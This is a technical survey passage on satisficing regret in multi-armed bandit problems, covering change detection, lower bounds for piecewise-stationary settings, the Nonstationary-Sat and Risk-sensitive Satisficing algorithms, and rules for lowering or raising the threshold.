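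A learner that knew when the arms changed could discard its old data and restart at each change. Michel and colleagues' constant bound for Simple-Sat implies that each restart would add at most about 40 to the regret in this example. If the changes divide the horizon into $L$ stationary segments, the total would be at most about $40L$, however long the horizon. One might guess that a learner that has to detect the changes itself would incur more regret per segment, but still a constant amount.

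In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues proved that a single change in the arms' means is enough to make worst-case satisficing regret grow with the horizon $T$ again. In their problem, the means jump at unknown times, and every segment has at least one arm whose mean is strictly above $S$. With two or more segments, the lowest worst-case satisficing regret that any learner can achieve is of order $L \log T$.

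### What it takes to notice that a good arm has turned bad

A learner that has settled on a good arm must watch for a drop in the arm's mean reward. If it reacts to every run of bad luck, it will keep leaving a good arm for a worse one, but waiting for strong evidence means losing 0.1 per step after a real drop.

Statisticians have long studied this trade-off, and Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey their methods. The best known is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". For each observation, it computes the logarithm of how much more probable that observation would be after the change than before it. In the two-arm example, a reward $r$ from the arm in use contributes

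$$\ln\frac{f_{0.5}(r)}{f_{0.7}(r)} = 0.2\,(0.6 - r),$$

where $f_\mu$ is the density of rewards with mean $\mu$. The learner thus adds up how far its rewards fall short of $S$, with surpluses counting against shortfalls. It resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative and raises an alarm when it passes a set level. While the arm is good, the sum keeps returning to zero. After the drop, the shortfall grows by 0.1 per step on average.

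Xie and colleagues illustrate the effect of the alarm level with a data stream whose noise has variance 1 and whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at step 500. CUSUM detects the change 60 steps later with an alarm level of 2, but would have raised a false alarm at step 112 with a level of 1.

If false alarms are to occur only once every $1/\alpha$ steps on average, the worst-case average delay must be at least about

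$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D},$$

where $D$ is the average evidence per reward, and CUSUM comes close to this limit when false alarms are rare. Here $D$ is 0.02. The table assumes that each false alarm adds 10 to satisficing regret, the price of about 100 tries of the poor arm.

| Average time between false alarms | Steps to notice the drop | Loss from the delay | Loss from false alarms over $10^6$ steps | Loss from false alarms over $10^{12}$ steps |
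|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 345 | 35 | 10,000 | $10^{10}$ |
| $10^6$ | 691 | 69 | 10 | $10^7$ |
| $10^9$ | 1,036 | 104 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| $10^{12}$ | 1,382 | 138 | 0.00001 | 10 |

With $T$ steps ahead, the learner does best with about one false alarm per $T$ steps. The evidence needed to raise an alarm grows like $\ln T$, so increasing $T$ from a million to $10^{12}$ doubles the loss from the delay, from 69 to 138.

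A stationary problem avoids this loss because old rewards stay relevant, so false alarms become rarer the longer the learner uses a good arm. When the mean can drop at any time, only recent rewards can show whether it has just dropped. Every step brings another chance of a false alarm, and the learner can make false alarms rarer only by requiring more evidence.

### Why no learner can avoid the growth

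For the lower bound, Zhang and colleagues use problems like this example. One of two arms has mean $S + \Delta$, the other has mean $S - \Delta$, and they swap at every change. For any learner, there are change times that make its expected satisficing regret at least of order

$$\frac{L}{\Delta}\ln\frac{\Delta^2 T}{L},$$

provided $L \ge 2$ and $T \ge 13L/\Delta^2$. With one swap and $\Delta = 0.1$, the second condition requires 2,600 steps.

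The proof uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory about guessing which of $n$ equally likely possibilities is true. If the data contain an amount of information $I$ about the answer, any guess is wrong with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{I + \ln 2}{\ln n}.$$

Here the possibilities are the times when a change could occur. Zhang and colleagues imagine an analyst who gets the learner's full record of choices and rewards and tries to determine when the change happened.

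When there are many changes, Zhang and colleagues divide the horizon into blocks and ask the analyst about one block at a time. After the learner has finished, the analyst also receives the true change times in all the other blocks, which they call a post-interaction reference. This information comes too late to help the learner, and it leaves the analyst with only one unknown change time. The proof can then bound the loss in each block separately and add up the results.

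The first argument needs at least three segments. The second arm is good only during a short window, and the first arm is good at all other times. For $\Delta = 0.1$ and a million steps, the window lasts 61 steps and has about 16,000 possible positions. Two problems with different windows differ on only 122 steps, too few for an analyst to find the window more than half the time. But if the learner took the wrong arm on at most a quarter as many steps as the window lasts, the analyst could find the window by looking for where the learner used the second arm most. The learner must therefore take the wrong arm on more steps than that at least half the time. A longer horizon allows more possible windows, so the windows can be longer and still be hard to find.

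With only two segments, there is one change and no short window. If the change could come at either step 1,000 or step 500,000, the two problems differ on all 499,000 steps in between, so the analyst can easily tell them apart. It therefore remained open whether a learner could keep its loss constant when there is only one change.

The second argument instead bounds how much the learner can learn without making mistakes. If the record so far makes it nearly certain that the chosen arm is good, its next reward adds little information. Zhang and colleagues prove that the information a reward gives about the change time is at most $4\Delta^2$ times the probability that the learner has chosen the wrong arm. The information in the whole record is therefore at most $4\Delta^2$ times the expected number of wrong choices.

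Yet the record must contain much information whatever the learner does. Both arms change together, and in any stretch of the horizon the learner takes at least one of them on about half the steps. That arm's average shows whether the change has happened. The analyst can therefore pick the right one of $n$ candidate times with probability at least 1/4, which by Fano's inequality requires at least $\frac14 \ln n - \ln 2$ of information. The number of candidate times grows almost in proportion to $T$, so the expected number of wrong choices must grow like $\ln T$.

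The two-world comparison behind the Lai–Robbins bound does not seem to give this result. There, the learner had to take a poor arm to get the evidence it needed. Here, a good arm also gives evidence, so we cannot infer the learner's regret from the amount of evidence it gathered.

For the two-arm example with one swap, the proof guarantees a loss of at least about 1.8 over a million steps and 9.7 over $10^{12}$, far less than the roughly 69 and 138 that a good detection method would lose.

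The theorem also assumes the worst change time for each horizon. If the swap comes at step 10,000, a learner could do well by starting with a low alarm level and raising it with the logarithm of the step number. False alarms would soon become rare enough to keep their expected total loss finite, and the delay would depend on $\ln 10{,}000$ no matter how long the learner continued. The worst-case loss grows with $T$ because a longer horizon allows a later change.

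### An algorithm with a matching rate

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, Nonstationary-Sat, alternates between looking for a good arm and checking the one it has found. The learner needs to know $S$, the number of arms $K$ and the horizon $T$, but not how many changes there will be. It keeps a list of recent rewards for each arm and looks at the last 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For the last $w$ rewards, it uses a margin of

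$$\beta(w) = \sqrt{\frac{2(4\ln T + \ln K)}{w}}.$$

The learner then proceeds as follows:

1. While it has no leader, take the arms in a fixed rotation.
2. After each reward, subtract the margin from that arm's average over every window. If any of the results is at least $S$, make the arm the leader and clear its list.
3. While there is a leader, take it at every step and add the margin to its average over every window. If any of the results is below $S$, drop the leader, clear its list and return to the rotation.

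The windows solve the problem Simple-Sat had after the swap. A window that starts after the swap contains none of the leader's earlier good rewards, however many there were. Short windows can reveal a large drop quickly, but a small drop shows up only in long ones.

With high probability, no window that lies within one segment is misleading. In each segment, the learner then accepts any given bad arm at most once, which can happen if old rewards still make it look good. Once the learner has accepted a good arm, it keeps that arm until the next change. The expected satisficing regret is at most of order

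$$\sum_{\ell}\;\sum_{i:\,\mu_{i,\ell} < S}\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_{i,\ell}} + \frac{\Delta_{i,\ell}}{(\Delta^*_\ell)^2}\right)\ln T,$$

where $\mu_{i,\ell}$ is arm $i$'s mean in segment $\ell$, and $\Delta_{i,\ell}$ and $\Delta^*_\ell$ are its satisficing gap and the exceeding gap in that segment. Apart from the factor $\ln T$, each segment adds the same kind of terms as Simple-Sat's bound.

The margin is very cautious. Suppose every average in the two-arm example equalled the true mean, and the arms swapped once during a million steps. The learner would need about 16,400 tries of each arm to accept the good one. After the swap, it would take about 15,000 steps to drop that arm, and then about 15,000 tries of each arm to accept the other. The total loss would be about 4,600, or about 9,300 over $10^{12}$ steps. Over a million steps, choosing at random would lose 50,000, while a well-tuned detection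 delay would lose roughly 69.

### When constant loss survives

Zhang and colleagues prove that Simple-Sat, with no restarts or windows, keeps satisficing regret constant even when the environment changes, if at least one arm stays strictly above $S$ throughout and no arm ever goes from meeting $S$ to missing it. The bound then depends on neither $T$ nor the number of segments.

The second condition is the main restriction, because it means that an arm above $S$ in the first segment can never fall below $S$ and so stays acceptable forever. The first condition only adds that the arm must not end up exactly at $S$. Arms may still get worse, for example from 0.9 to 0.65 when $S$ is 0.6, and bad arms may become good.

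Old data do no harm in this case. A bad arm that improves may still look bad because of its early rewards, but the learner can use another good arm instead. Once an arm meets the threshold, using it never adds regret, so the learner need not watch for a drop. The learner can still incur regret in two ways. A bad arm's rewards may make it look acceptable before it is, or unlucky rewards may pull every average below $S$, even that of the arm that always meets it, so that the learner picks at random. The proof for Simple-Sat limits how often each happens. If one arm stays at 0.7 while the other rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and later to 0.65, the same calculation as for Simple-Sat gives a regret bound of about 100, compared with 40 if neither arm changes.

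A service whose configurations only get faster would fit these conditions, but a retailer whose customers' tastes shift would not. Zhang and colleagues leave open which kinds of change allow constant loss, and whether one algorithm can have constant loss in this special case and the best possible rate in general. Simple-Sat fails badly after a swap, while Nonstationary-Sat needs on the order of $\ln T$ tries to accept its first arm even if nothing changes.

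### Changes that the learner does not need to notice

The usual measure for changing environments is dynamic regret, which compares each choice with the arm that is best at that moment. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that no learner can keep it below the order of $\sqrt{T}$ if there may be two changes. An arm that the learner has stopped using can become the best without the learner noticing. If the learner checks this arm at $k$ evenly spaced times, it loses reward on the $k$ checks and may miss an improvement for $T/k$ steps. The total loss is smallest when $k$ is about $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000 for a million steps.

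Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, prove a worst-case lower bound of order $\sqrt{KLT}$ for $K$ arms, $L$ segments and $T$ rounds. Their method tries every arm at regular intervals to detect changes in arms it would otherwise rarely try.

A satisficing learner can ignore such changes as long as the arm it plays stays above $S$. In one of Garivier and Moulines' simulations, three arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The third arm's probability jumps to 0.9 at step 3,000 and returns to 0.4 at step 5,000. A learner that always plays the first arm has a dynamic regret of 800 by the end. With a threshold of 0.45, its satisficing regret is zero.

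Loss also grows logarithmically in other problems where the learner can see the important changes. *Distribution-dependent and Time-uniform Bounds for Piecewise i.i.d Bandits* (Mukherjee and Maillard, 2019) assumes that every arm changes at the same time, as when a bacterium's response to all treatments shifts at once. The learner can then detect the change from the arm it is already using. With further conditions on the size and spacing of the changes, standard regret can be logarithmic without forced checks of other arms.

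Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation*, find the same rate for a controller designed to keep a system's output steady. With the right settings, the output contains only unavoidable noise, whose power is known, so a rise above that level signals a change. The controller's regret is of order $(C+1)\log T$ for $C$ changes, if the changes are detectable and far enough apart. Like $S$, the known noise level makes it possible to detect a problem from current performance.

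### A benchmark that changes with the environment

Zhang and colleagues keep $S$ fixed while the arms change. If both arms in the example fell by 0.3, no arm would meet $S = 0.6$, and every learner would lose at least 0.2 per step. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, use a standard that can change with the environment. They compare the learner's rewards with those of a "satisficing action sequence", which specifies an action for every step and may use information about the environment that the learner doesn't have.

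The learner's regret is the reward of a comparison sequence of arms minus the learner's own reward, so it is negative when the learner earns more. One such sequence is the best one with at most $m$ stretches, each using a single arm. Another stays with an arm until it is more than a tolerance $D$ below the current best, then switches to the best arm. Neither sequence depends on a fixed level of reward, so if all arms become worse by the same amount, the standard falls with them.

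The learner starts with a prior belief about how the environment changes. Min and Russo adapt the satisficing Thompson sampling of Russo and Van Roy to aim at the chosen sequence, and bound its average regret per step by

$$\sqrt{\Gamma \cdot \bar I}.$$

Here $\bar I$ is the information per step the learner needs to follow the sequence, and $\Gamma$ is again the squared regret per unit of information. Following a sequence that rarely switches takes little information, even if the rewards change constantly. For two arms, noise of variance 1 and one switch in a million steps, the bound on total regret is about 10,900. The bound grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, much faster than the $\log T$ growth possible with a fixed threshold.

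A moving standard is more useful when rewards fluctuate too quickly to track. In one of Min and Russo's examples, each arm's mean has a fixed part and a part that changes almost completely from one step to the next. Ordinary Thompson sampling keeps exploring to learn the changing part's current value, which is useless by the next step. The satisficing version looks for the arm with the highest fixed part and can settle on it.

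## Thresholds set too low, too high or adjusted, 2017–2026

Satisficing regret depends on a chosen threshold, and changing that threshold can change which of two learners has lower regret. Suppose three arms have means of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5. One learner always takes the 0.8 arm. Another takes the 0.95 arm on nine steps out of ten and the 0.5 arm on the tenth. The table gives their regret after 10,000 steps.

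| Measure | Always the 0.8 arm | Mostly the 0.95 arm |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing regret, $S = 0.5$ | 0 | 0 |
| Satisficing regret, $S = 0.8$ | 0 | 300 |
| Satisficing regret, $S = 0.9$ | 1,000 | 400 |
| Satisficing regret, $S = 1$ | 2,000 | 950 |
| Standard regret | 1,500 | 450 |

With $S = 0.8$, the first learner has a perfect score, although it loses 0.15 per step relative to the best arm. The second learner scores better once the threshold exceeds about 0.83.

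With $S = 1$, even the best arm adds 0.05 to satisficing regret at each step, so regret grows linearly for every learner, and eventually at the same rate for all learners that converge on the best arm. Over a million steps, UCB1 and Thompson sampling would both incur an unavoidable regret of 50,000, plus a much smaller amount that depends on the algorithm.

The objection is weak when the threshold comes from a real need. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, give the example of an animal that must find food about every second day to survive. Its threshold is a success rate of at least 0.5, however good the best feeding ground is. Choosing $S$ is more of a problem when $S$ is a guess about what the arms can deliver.

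### What each kind of error costs

When $S$ is too low, the obvious remedy is to choose the arm that looks best among those above $S$. Michel and colleagues' constant bound for Sat-UCB still holds with this change.

But using UCB1 to choose among the arms above $S$ works only if the best arm's average is above $S$. Suppose two arms have means of 0.8 and 0.95, the noise has variance 1 and $S$ is 0.7. The better arm's first reward is below 0.7 about 40% of the time. If the other arm's average then stays above 0.7, the learner never tries the better arm again. No other rule can solve the problem completely, because a learner with logarithmic standard regret on every problem must keep returning to arms below $S$.

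When $S$ is too high, the learner can fall back on a standard algorithm, as Sat-UCB and Feng and colleagues' SELECT do. A threshold that is too high therefore leads to a much smaller shortfall than one that is too low. Suppose a user of the same two arms needs a mean of 0.9. If the user sets $S$ to 1, Sat-UCB takes the 0.8 arm at most about 1,230 times in a million steps, going by its long-run rate, so the total shortfall below 0.9 is at most about 123. If the user sets $S$ to 0.7 and the learner settles on the 0.8 arm, the shortfall is about 100,000.

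### Using the threshold to find the best arm

When only the best arm meets the threshold, satisficing finds it, and researchers at Tokyo Denki University have developed several algorithms from this idea. Kohno and Takahashi (2013), in *Loosely Symmetric model that Senses an Environmental Change by Self-Organizing*, used a model that pulls the estimate for any rarely tried arm towards a reference level. The learner tries these arms only when no arm does better than that level, because they then look best.

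An earlier version fixed the reference level at 0.5. With many good arms, the learner stopped searching too soon, and with only poor arms it never stopped. Kohno and Takahashi therefore let the level follow the rewards, starting from 0.5:

$$S_{t+1} = \alpha S_t + (1-\alpha)\, r_t.$$

They tested this on 16 arms whose success rates changed at random every 10,000 steps, averaging over 1,000 runs of 50,000 steps. The learner found the best arm more often than UCB1-tuned, a refined version of UCB1. When it also gave old data slightly less weight at every step, it recovered quickly after each change, but the same discounting made UCB1-tuned worse.

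Tamatsukuri and Takahashi studied Risk-sensitive Satisficing, a much simpler rule with a fixed threshold $S$. The learner takes the arm with the highest score $n_i(\hat\mu_i - S)$, which is the arm's total surplus or shortfall against the threshold so far. In their example, one arm has averaged 0.4 over seven tries and another 0.6 over two. With $S = 0.3$, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so the learner takes the first arm, which has a lower average but more tries. With $S = 0.7$, the scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so it takes the second.

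When the arms' averages are below the threshold, the learner can even choose an arm with a lower average because it has been tried fewer times. With $S = 0.7$, an arm that has averaged 0.4 over two tries scores −0.6, while one that has averaged 0.6 over seven tries scores −0.7, so the learner chooses the first.

Each try changes the chosen arm's score by the reward minus $S$, which is $\mu_i - S$ on average, and leaves the other scores unchanged. In the two-arm example with means of 0.7 and 0.5 and $S = 0.6$, each try raises the good arm's score or lowers the poor arm's score by 0.1 on average. An arm with a mean of 0.2 would lose 0.4 per try, so the learner would drop it sooner. An ordinary average does not drift steadily like this, because it settles near the arm's true mean.

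Tamatsukuri and Takahashi first proved that the learner eventually takes only arms above $S$, if there are any. It must take at least one of these good arms infinitely often, because otherwise their scores would stop changing while the scores of the arms below $S$ fell without limit. The score of a good arm that the learner keeps taking eventually rises above zero and stays there. If the learner also kept taking a bad arm, that arm's score would fall towards minus infinity, so the learner would soon choose the good arm instead.

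Their second result concerns standard regret when $S$ lies midway between the two highest means, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. For rewards of 0 or 1, they bound it by

$$\sum_{i \ne 1} (\mu_1 - \mu_i)\left(\frac12 + \frac{4\sigma_i^2}{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the larger of the standard deviations of arm $i$ and the best arm. For success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, this is about 5 for any horizon. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi acknowledge in a footnote that the proof is not strict. It treats the numbers of tries as fixed in advance and assumes that the learner already takes the best arm almost all the time.

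A counting argument like the one for Simple-Sat avoids these approximations and works whenever some arm is strictly above the threshold. Let $-M$ be the lowest score the best arm would ever reach if the learner took it forever. The learner takes a bad arm only if that arm's score is at least as high as the best arm's, and so at least $-M$. Each try lowers the bad arm's score on average, so the score can be at or above $-M$ for only a limited number of tries.

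With Gaussian noise of variance 1, $M$ is at most $1/(2\Delta_S^*)$ on average, where $\Delta_S^*$ is the exceeding gap. The satisficing regret then comes to at most about

$$\sum_{i:\,\mu_i<S}\left(\frac{1}{2\Delta_i^S} + \frac{1}{2\Delta_S^*}\right),$$

where $\Delta_i^S$ is the arm's satisficing gap. For $S = 0.6$ in the two-arm example, this is about 10, the same as Simple-Sat's bound for Gaussian noise. For $S = 0.69$ it is about 53, compared with 953 for Simple-Sat.

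### How much the learner has to know

In simulations with success rates of 0.501 and 0.499, Risk-sensitive Satisficing almost always chose the better arm after a million steps, and its standard regret stayed below the calculated limit of about 500. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi also tested it on 100 arms with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It found the best arm faster than UCB1-tuned and a method that gradually reduces its random exploration. It also beat "policy satisficing", a baseline that is essentially Simple-Sat, whose regret rose quickly because it kept picking at random among the 100 arms.

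UCB1-tuned did not have the threshold, which gave the other learner information about where the best arm stood relative to the rest. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call having such a threshold a type of "cheating", but they argue that a learner should use the information when it is available. They also point out that any value between the two highest means is sufficient.

With 100 arms, that interval is about 0.01 wide on average. Even someone who knew how the success rates were drawn would often set the threshold outside it. The best fixed choice is $S = 0.99$, and exactly one arm lies above it in about 37% of cases. In another 37% no arm does, and in the rest two or more do.

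### When no arm reaches the target

If every arm misses the threshold, all the scores under Risk-sensitive Satisficing keep falling. The learner takes whichever arm has the smallest total shortfall so far, and in the long run it takes each arm in proportion to $1/(S - \mu_i)$. With $S = 0.8$ in the two-arm example, it takes the poor arm on a quarter of its steps, so its standard regret grows by 0.05 per step.

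Shinriki and colleagues studied this case to see how a goal that an animal or person has not yet reached can guide their choices. They divide each score by the total number of tries, $N$, and add $S$. This changes no choices, because it keeps the arms in the same order, and it turns the score into an estimate of the arm's mean:

$$q_i = \left(1 - \frac{n_i}{N}\right) S + \frac{n_i}{N}\,\hat\mu_i.$$

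The formula has the form of a Bayesian estimate in which $S$ is the prior guess for every arm. The prior counts as much as $N - n_i$ observations, so it gains weight whenever the learner chooses an arm other than $i$. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the prior's weight is fixed at the start, so Shinriki and colleagues call their model "Bayesian-like".

Shinriki and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they call "pseudo-forgetting", by simulating two arms with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8 and a threshold of 0.6. The learner alternated between the arms for 100 steps and then always chose the one with the higher estimate. If the observed averages equal the true rates, the worse arm's estimate is 0.4 at step 100, rises to 0.58 by step 1,000 and then approaches 0.6, although the learner has forgotten nothing.

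It does no harm here because the good arm's estimate is above 0.6. If the threshold were 0.9, both estimates would stay below it. The neglected arm's estimate would rise towards 0.9 until it overtook the other, and the learner would try the poor arm again. In the long run, the learner would choose the poor arm on one step in eight.

The model also predicts that an animal's valuation of a food source it has abandoned will move towards its current aspiration level, so making the animal hungrier should change that valuation. Two rival models of forgetting predict that the valuation will return to a default value that does not depend on the aspiration level. The simulation could not distinguish the models because all the default values were also 0.6, and Shinriki and colleagues have not yet compared their model with behavioural data.

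Shinriki and colleagues also ran their eight-arm simulation with a threshold of $S = 1$, which no arm could reach. The standard regret of Risk-sensitive Satisficing then grew linearly. If the eight success rates were evenly spaced, this regret would grow by about 0.22 per step, compared with 0.39 for picking arms at random.

Softsatisficing, a randomized version, had almost exactly the same regret. This makes sense because below the threshold it picks each arm with probability proportional to $1/(S - \hat\mu_i)$, the same proportions that the original rule reaches in the long run.

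### Lowering the target

Shinriki and colleagues also tested a version that lowers an unattainable threshold as evidence comes in. Let $g$ be the arm with the highest average. For every other arm $j$, the learner computes

$$\tau_j = e^{-n_j\, d(\hat\mu_j,\, \hat\mu_g)}, \qquad S_j = \hat\mu_g + \frac{\tau_j}{1-\tau_j}(\hat\mu_g - \hat\mu_j),$$

where $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for rewards of 0 or 1. It then uses the largest $S_j$ as its threshold, unless the original threshold is lower.

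Suppose the original threshold is 1, the leading arm averages 0.7, and the only other arm averages 0.5. The threshold is still 1 after five tries of the other arm, then falls to about 0.74 after 20 tries and 0.703 after 50. As the threshold approaches 0.7, the leading arm's shortfall shrinks and the learner uses that arm more often.

With $S = 1$ at the start, this version had lower standard regret than Sat-UCB+ in the eight-arm simulation. Shinriki and colleagues give no guarantee for it, and the finite-regret result for a fixed threshold does not carry over. They based the formula on IMED, an existing algorithm for finding the best arm. With two arms, once the threshold has started to fall, the learner makes the same choices as IMED. In the example, it tries the weaker arm for the 21st time after about 114 tries of the leader, and for the 51st time only after about 3,900. The number of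 times it tries the weaker arm therefore grows roughly like $\log T$, as with other good algorithms that look for the best arm.

### Raising the threshold during learning

A learner that has found a good-enough arm could also raise $S$ and look for a better one. *Satisficing and update of its reference value in n-armed bandit problems*, by Gotoda, Oyo and Takahasi, and *Improvement of reinforcement learning with satisficing and online update*, by Kohno and Takahashi, both propose updating the threshold during learning. In 1996, Gilboa and Schmeidler had already used occasional ambitious aspiration levels in the same way.

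Suppose a learner with $S = 0.6$ has settled on the 0.7 arm and hardly tried a second one. It raises $S$ to 0.72 and tries the second arm 50 times. If that arm's mean is 0.9, its average will still be below 0.72 about 10% of the time. If the learner then went back to the 0.7 arm for good, it would lose 0.2 on every later step. Averaged over all cases, including those where the second arm passes, the loss over a million steps would be about 20,000.

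The learner can make this mistake rarer by repeating the test. But if the second arm's mean is 0.5, each test adds 10 to standard regret and 5 to satisficing regret measured against the original threshold of 0.6. Both then grow logarithmically if the learner repeats the test each time the number of steps has grown tenfold. A learner that keeps raising its threshold therefore loses the constant bound it had when the threshold stayed at 0.6.

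No rule for adjusting $S$ from the learner's own rewards can give constant standard regret on every problem, because the Lai–Robbins bound still applies. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi extend their finite-regret result to a varying threshold, but the threshold must eventually stay strictly between the two highest means. A learner can't guarantee this from rewards alone. If early rewards average 0.5 on the 0.9 arm and 0.7 on the 0.7 arm, a threshold set midway between those averages is 0.6. The learner then stays with the 0.7 arm and gets no new rewards from the 0.9 arm that would correct the threshold.

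Tamatsukuri and Takahashi also suggest running several learners in parallel with increasing thresholds. If one learner succeeds and the next fails, the best mean lies between their thresholds, and new learners can narrow that range. With noisy rewards, however, each success or failure is uncertain, and a learner needs more tries to tell which occurred as the range narrows.

Ortner accepts this limit in the proposal for a project on the boundary between satisficing and optimization. The project will study algorithms that alternate between satisficing at the current threshold and adapting that threshold. Ortner says these algorithms cannot improve the overall theoretical guarantees but may perform better in practice and give new insight into why regret stays constant in satisficing and grows in optimization. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) is funding the work from September 2025 to September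 2027.

Michel and colleagues simulated Sat-UCB+ with unattainable thresholds and found that standard regret was lower the closer $S$ was to the best mean. They see this as a reason to try adapting the threshold. They set $S$ by hand in those tests, so an adaptive version would first have to learn a suitable value, and the tries needed to learn it would add to its regret.
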